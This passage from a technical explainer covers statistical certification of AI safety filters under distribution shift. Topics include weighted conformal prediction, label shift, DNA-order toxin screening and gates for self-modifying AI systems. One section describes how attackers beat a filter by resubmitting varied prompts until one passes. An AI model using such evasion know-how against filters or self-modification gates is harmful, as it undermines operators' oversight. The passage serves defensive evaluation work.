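3. Sort the disagreements, and use the first value at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α of the total as the cut-off.

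Weighted conformal prediction with equal weights is ordinary split conformal prediction. If a rare language's share of all traffic rises from 10% to 50%, each held-out prompt in that language gets a weight of 5 and every other prompt gets 5/9. Prediction sets for the new traffic then contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α, at any sample size, if the weights are exactly right.

The correction reduces the effective sample size. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 held-out prompts with these weights are about as informative as 360 unweighted ones. An operator who wants a high-probability certificate could keep all 100 prompts in the rare language and a random ninth of the other 900. The roughly 200 that remain are independent draws from the new mix, so the exact binomial test applies to them. No weighting can correct for a language that is missing from the sample.

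In practice the operator has to estimate the weights, usually by comparing unlabelled prompts from the old and new traffic. Gupta and colleagues extended histogram binning to changed inputs. If the weights are known and lie between two positive limits, their method bounds the error of the weighted frequency in each bin for finite samples. The bound grows with the square of the ratio between the limits, which is 81 in this example. If the weights are estimated, the proof shows only that the error eventually shrinks to zero, provided the estimates converge to the true weights. That convergence requires assumptions about the data, so the result is no longer distribution-free.

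*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2023), by Barber, Candès and colleagues, covers changes of unknown form. The operator fixes weights without looking at the data, for example by giving older prompts less weight. The guarantee is then

P(the set omits the true label) ≤ α + Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ,

where w̃ᵢ is held-out prompt i's share of the total weight. The term dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the data would change if prompt i and the new prompt swapped places. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For exchangeable data it is zero.

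Suppose the prompts are independent, 900 of the 1,000 held-out ones predate a change, and the distance between the old and new sources is 0.05. Then dᵢ is at most 0.1 for each old prompt. With equal weights, the limit on the error rises by 9 percentage points. Giving each old prompt a weight of 0.01 reduces this to 0.8 points, but the cut-off then depends almost entirely on the 100 recent prompts. The operator can run the method without knowing how the source changed, but needs a limit on the distance to quantify the guarantee. They can't get that limit from unlabelled prompts alone, because the distance also depends on the labels.

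### A different share of harmful inputs

After recalibration, the two-score filter gives each prompt a score of either 0.025 or 0.4. If the share of harmful prompts then rises from 10% to 30%, the filter still gives a score of 0.4 to 80% of harmful prompts and 13% of harmless ones.

| Traffic | Score | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, 1,000 prompts | 0.025 | 20 | 780 | 2.5% |
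| Old, 1,000 prompts | 0.4 | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| New, 3,000 prompts | 0.025 | 180 | 1,820 | 9% |
| New, 3,000 prompts | 0.4 | 720 | 280 | 72% |

The scores now understate harm, but a simple correction repairs them. If π is the old share of harmful prompts and π′ the new one,

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

Here the factor is (3/7)/(1/9), or about 3.9. It changes 0.025 to 0.09 and 0.4 to 0.72, which match the new frequencies exactly. The correction works only if the scores were already calibrated. The filter's original scores of 0.1 and 0.7 were not, and the correction changes them to 0.3 and 0.9 instead of 0.09 and 0.72.

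The operator can estimate the new share of harmful prompts without labeling the new prompts. If all the prompts were harmless, 13% would score 0.4, and if all were harmful, 80% would. A third of the new prompts score 0.4, which is three tenths of the way from 13% to 80%, so the estimated share is 30%.

When the harmful share of prompts rises in this example, the miss rate stays at 20% but the false omission rate rises from 2.5% to 9%. A miss-rate threshold chosen on harmful examples alone therefore keeps its guarantee as long as the distribution of harmful prompts doesn't change. A certificate that the false omission rate is at most 5% no longer holds once the harmful share exceeds about 19%. A fall in the harmful share would lower the false omission rate.

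An operator who expects the share of harmful prompts to vary can bound the error rates for harmful and harmless prompts separately, then calculate the maximum false omission rate for any share. If the filter allows at most 25% of harmful prompts and at least 80% of harmless ones, the false omission rate is at most 3.4% when a tenth of prompts are harmful and 11.8% when three tenths are. This calculation and the odds correction both fail if the additional harmful prompts are a new kind that scores lower.

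None of these methods helps when the meaning of the labels changes. Suppose a new policy counts some medical advice as harmful, and 40 of the 800 prompts that the filter allowed in the old traffic contain such advice. The false omission rate rises from 2.5% to 7.5%, and the miss rate rises from 20% to 43%. The prompts and their scores haven't changed, so an operator who monitors only those would not notice. The remedy is to relabel the sample under the new policy.

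### DNA orders from unfamiliar families

Companies that make DNA to order check whether a requested sequence resembles a known hazard. *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) tested this kind of screening on toxins from groups of organisms absent from the reference data. It used 200 toxins and 400 harmless proteins from UniProt, a public database. For each of ten taxonomic families, the study set aside that family's toxins and used the remaining data to fit a score and choose a threshold by conformal risk control, with a target miss rate of 5%. The score combined sequence similarity, hazard ratings from five language models, and the similarity of a protein's written description to those of known toxins.

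Because Hasan chose each threshold using only hazards, the miss-rate target doesn't depend on the share of hazards, which is a third in the sample but far below 1% among real orders. Each threshold was based on 51 to 58 hazards, which allowed at most one miss. The screener missed none of the 138 toxins from families it had not seen, and it flagged a harmless protein in one of 276 tests. With sequence similarity as the only signal, it flagged every harmless protein, because a threshold low enough to catch the toxins was below every harmless protein's score.

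The guarantee is much weaker than these results. Hasan calculated a ceiling on the miss rate by adding the 5% target to an estimate of the distance between the held-out and test scores. The ceiling was between 24% and 49%, depending on the family. Hasan acknowledges that the estimate approximates the quantity in Barber and colleagues' theorem and is not an upper bound on it, so the ceiling is not proven.

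The perfect record on ten families doesn't show how the screener would treat an eleventh either. If the families were drawn at random, zero failures in ten is compatible, at 95% confidence, with failures in a quarter of all families. The label may also have leaked into the screener's inputs. A protein counts as a toxin if it has a particular UniProt keyword, and two of the three signals use an annotation that lists a protein's keywords. If that keyword was still in the list, near-perfect separation is unsurprising, and a customer with bad intentions would not supply the keyword.

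Hasan concludes that the number of labelled hazards is the main constraint, since a target of 0.1% requires at least 999. This holds for toxin families like those in the sample. For new families, the estimated distance adds 19 to 44 percentage points to the ceiling and the sample size adds less than two, so more toxins from familiar families may do little to lower the ceiling.

### Inputs chosen to pass the filter

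Attackers break exchangeability more directly, because their prompts depend on the filter's verdicts. People wrote the harmful prompts in the held-out sample before the operator chose the threshold. An attacker can send variations of a request until one passes, then reuse that one, and the filter will miss every copy. If the filter misses 5% of harmful prompts and the attempts are independent, an attacker has a 92% chance of getting at least one of 50 attempts through.

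Weights can't correct for this, because the successful prompts may be of a kind that had almost no chance of appearing in the sample. Hasan leaves such inputs out of scope. An operator can add successful attacks to a new sample and choose a new threshold. But the new certificate is based on the attacks collected so far, and attackers will adapt to the new threshold too.

### Many certificates over time

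Certifying a new threshold after every change, like testing many thresholds on one sample, increases the chance of at least one false certificate. If an operator issues 20 independent certificates at δ = 0.05, that chance can be as high as 64%. If the certificates depend on each other, the only general upper limit is the sum of their failure probabilities, which is 100% here.

The operator can keep the total chance of a false certificate within 5% by dividing that 5% among the certificates. An equal division, as in the Bonferroni correction, requires knowing how many certificates there will be. If the number isn't fixed, certificate k can receive 0.05/(k(k + 1)), because these amounts never add up to more than 0.05. The table shows the smallest number of allowed prompts, all harmless, that can certify a 5% error budget. A single certificate at δ = 0.05 requires 59 prompts.

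| Certificate | Equal division among 20 | Open-ended division |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 117 | 72 |
| 20th | 117 | 177 |
| 100th | Not covered | 239 |

The requirement grows slowly, but each test still needs valid data. An operator who revises a classifier after studying its mistakes on a held-out sample can't treat that sample as fresh evidence for the revised version.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) measured how much harder certification becomes when δ is divided in this way. Despite its title, the study used ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs rather than changed data. It tested rules for deciding which predictions to accept from a network that classified 92.9% of the photographs correctly. One 95% guarantee covered 315 rules, made up of five scores, 21 thresholds and three sample sizes. Each rule was therefore allowed a failure probability of only 0.016%, and certifying an error rate of at most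 5% required at least 171 accepted images, even if the network classified all of them correctly.

With 1,000 labelled images, the best rule certified for the 5% target accepted 84.8% of test images, and 2.05% of those predictions were wrong. A higher threshold, certified only for a 10% target, accepted 94.0% with an error rate of 4.45%. That error rate is also below 5%, so the caution built into certification lowered acceptance by about nine percentage points. With 250 labelled images, the best rule accepted 70.8%. A score based on the distance between an image's internal representation and the average for its class ranked errors less well, and it could not be certified at 5% with 250 images. These figures come from a single training run.

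A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof with a statistical test on fresh data. They divide the allowed error probability among an open-ended series of tests to limit the probability of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement. In simulations of 40 rounds, at most 0.2% of runs accepted such a change, compared with 3.4% to 4.0% when each test had its own 5% significance level.

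Almost all the errors the stricter rule prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect, and very few were acceptances of harmful changes. The rule also accepted fewer useful changes: 5.0 improvements per run instead of 5.4 when the largest available improvements were big, and 0.3 instead of 1.3 when all improvements were small. With at most 512 observations per test, the chance of accepting one small improvement fell from 29% at the 5% level to 5% at the level for the tenth test. With that much data, no test at the tenth test's level could have raised this chance above 15%.

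Checking one threshold repeatedly as labels arrive requires a bound that holds at every sample size at once. Gupta and colleagues give such a bound for binned frequencies. With a single bin, 1,000 prompts, 5% of them harmful, and δ = 10%, its margin is about 8 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for a bound that assumes a sample size fixed in advance. With the wider margin, the operator may stop collecting labels whenever the result is good enough.

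### Adjusting the threshold after every outcome

Gibbs and Candès took another approach in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Their method doesn't certify a threshold. It changes the target error level after each outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the latest prediction set omitted the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. An error makes the next set more cautious, and a correct set makes the next one slightly less so.

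The guarantee follows from adding up the steps. If αₜ falls below 0, the method outputs every label and can't make an error, and if it rises above 1, the method outputs none and must make one. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which is possible only if errors occur at a rate close to α. After T rounds the difference is at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

For a target and starting level of 10% and a step size of 0.005, the bound is 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 rounds. It holds for every sequence of inputs and labels, including one that an adversary chooses.

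This error rate is an average over time, so many errors may occur right after the data changes. A method can also achieve it without any information about the inputs, just as an ignorant forecaster can be calibrated. For example, outputting both labels nine times out of ten and no label the tenth time would give a 10% error rate. The average also covers all inputs, so the method doesn't control the miss rate unless the operator applies it to harmful prompts alone.

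The method also needs the true label after every round, which a filter rarely gets. If the operator counted every unreported miss as a correct decision, αₜ would keep rising and the filter would become more permissive.

### A gate for self-modification

An AI system that keeps modifying itself could need an unlimited number of these decisions. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers a gate that accepts or rejects each proposed modification. At step n, the gate accepts a share δₙ of unsafe modifications and a share TPRₙ of safe ones. Here δₙ is an error rate of the gate, not the failure probability of a certificate. Scrivens requires the sum of all δₙ to be finite, so that total risk is bounded, and the sum of all TPRₙ to be infinite, so that the gate keeps accepting useful changes.

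The main theorem states that no classifier can meet both conditions under these assumptions:

- The features of safe and unsafe modifications overlap, so that any region containing some of the safe ones also contains some of the unsafe ones.
- Both distributions stay the same over time, and a measure of the difference between them, the Rényi divergence, is finite.
- The risk follows a power law, δₙ ≤ c/nᵖ with p > 1.

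The proof uses the inequality TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β, where β is below 1. If δₙ is 1/n² and β is 3/4, the right-hand side shrinks like 1/n^1.5, so its sum over n is finite.

The third assumption is essential. Suppose the feature is normally distributed for both kinds of modification, with the same spread and means one standard deviation apart. Let δₙ = 1/(n ln² n) for n ≥ 3. This falls more slowly than any power law n⁻ᵖ with p > 1, but its sum is still finite, about 1.07.

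1. Let zₙ be the cut-off above which a share δₙ of unsafe modifications lie. At a feature value x, the density of safe modifications is exp(x − ½) times that of unsafe ones, so TPRₙ is at least δₙ × exp(zₙ − ½).
2. For large n, zₙ is greater than √(ln n), so TPRₙ is at least exp(√(ln n) − ½)/(n ln² n).
3. With u = ln n, the sum of the δₙ behaves like the integral of 1/u², which is finite. The sum of the TPRₙ grows at least as fast as the integral of exp(√u)/u², up to a constant. That integral is infinite, because exp(√u) eventually outgrows every power of u.

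This gate meets both conditions, and multiplying every δₙ by a small constant would bring the total risk below any chosen limit without changing the argument. Scrivens acknowledges that the theorem may not cover such schedules. An appendix extends the impossibility result to every schedule with a finite sum, but the extension relies on a bound that grows with the number of steps, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

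The escape has little practical value. If every proposal were safe, the gate would accept about 7 of the first thousand, 15 of the first million and 38 of the first trillion. Scrivens also calculates the best any gate could do over a fixed number of steps, which is 87 acceptances in a million steps with a total risk of 1 and the same two distributions. This maximum grows without limit as the number of steps increases, but very slowly.

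Wu and colleagues prove a stronger impossibility for cases where the strength of the evidence is limited. If no result is more than C times as likely for the actual modification as for one that brings no improvement, the expected number of acceptances is at most C times the total error budget, whatever the schedule. The two normal distributions don't satisfy this condition, because their likelihood ratio grows without limit in the tail. A gate with only a hundred possible scores would satisfy it if unsafe modifications could receive every one of those scores.

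More evidence per modification has the opposite effect. If the gate can make m independent measurements of this kind, their average separates the two groups by √m standard deviations instead of one. At step one million, with δₙ = 1/n², 50 measurements are enough to accept half of the safe modifications. The power law is no obstacle when the amount of evidence grows with the number of steps, but the theorem's second assumption rules out such growth.

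The experiments in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) don't test the difficult part of the theorem. All 18 classifier configurations failed the two conditions on a small neural controller, but the baseline classifiers ran at fixed thresholds with roughly constant error rates, and any constant rate above zero has an infinite sum. In a separate test with synthetic data, the best classifier accepted 86% of safe modifications and 18.5% of unsafe ones, and it failed for the same reason.

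Scrivens's alternative is a verifier that accepts any modification within a calculated distance of a controller already known to be safe. In one test it accepted all 500 proposed modifications without an error, but they were about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers had classified. It accepted none when the modifications were as large as those. In a harder simulation, one of five runs produced 6 false acceptances in 400 checks.

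Scrivens also tried the verifier while fine-tuning the language model Qwen2.5-7B, using an estimate of the safe distance. The model passed all 42 full checks when ten test prompts defined safety, but with fifty prompts it failed 20 of 49 and was unsafe at the end of training.
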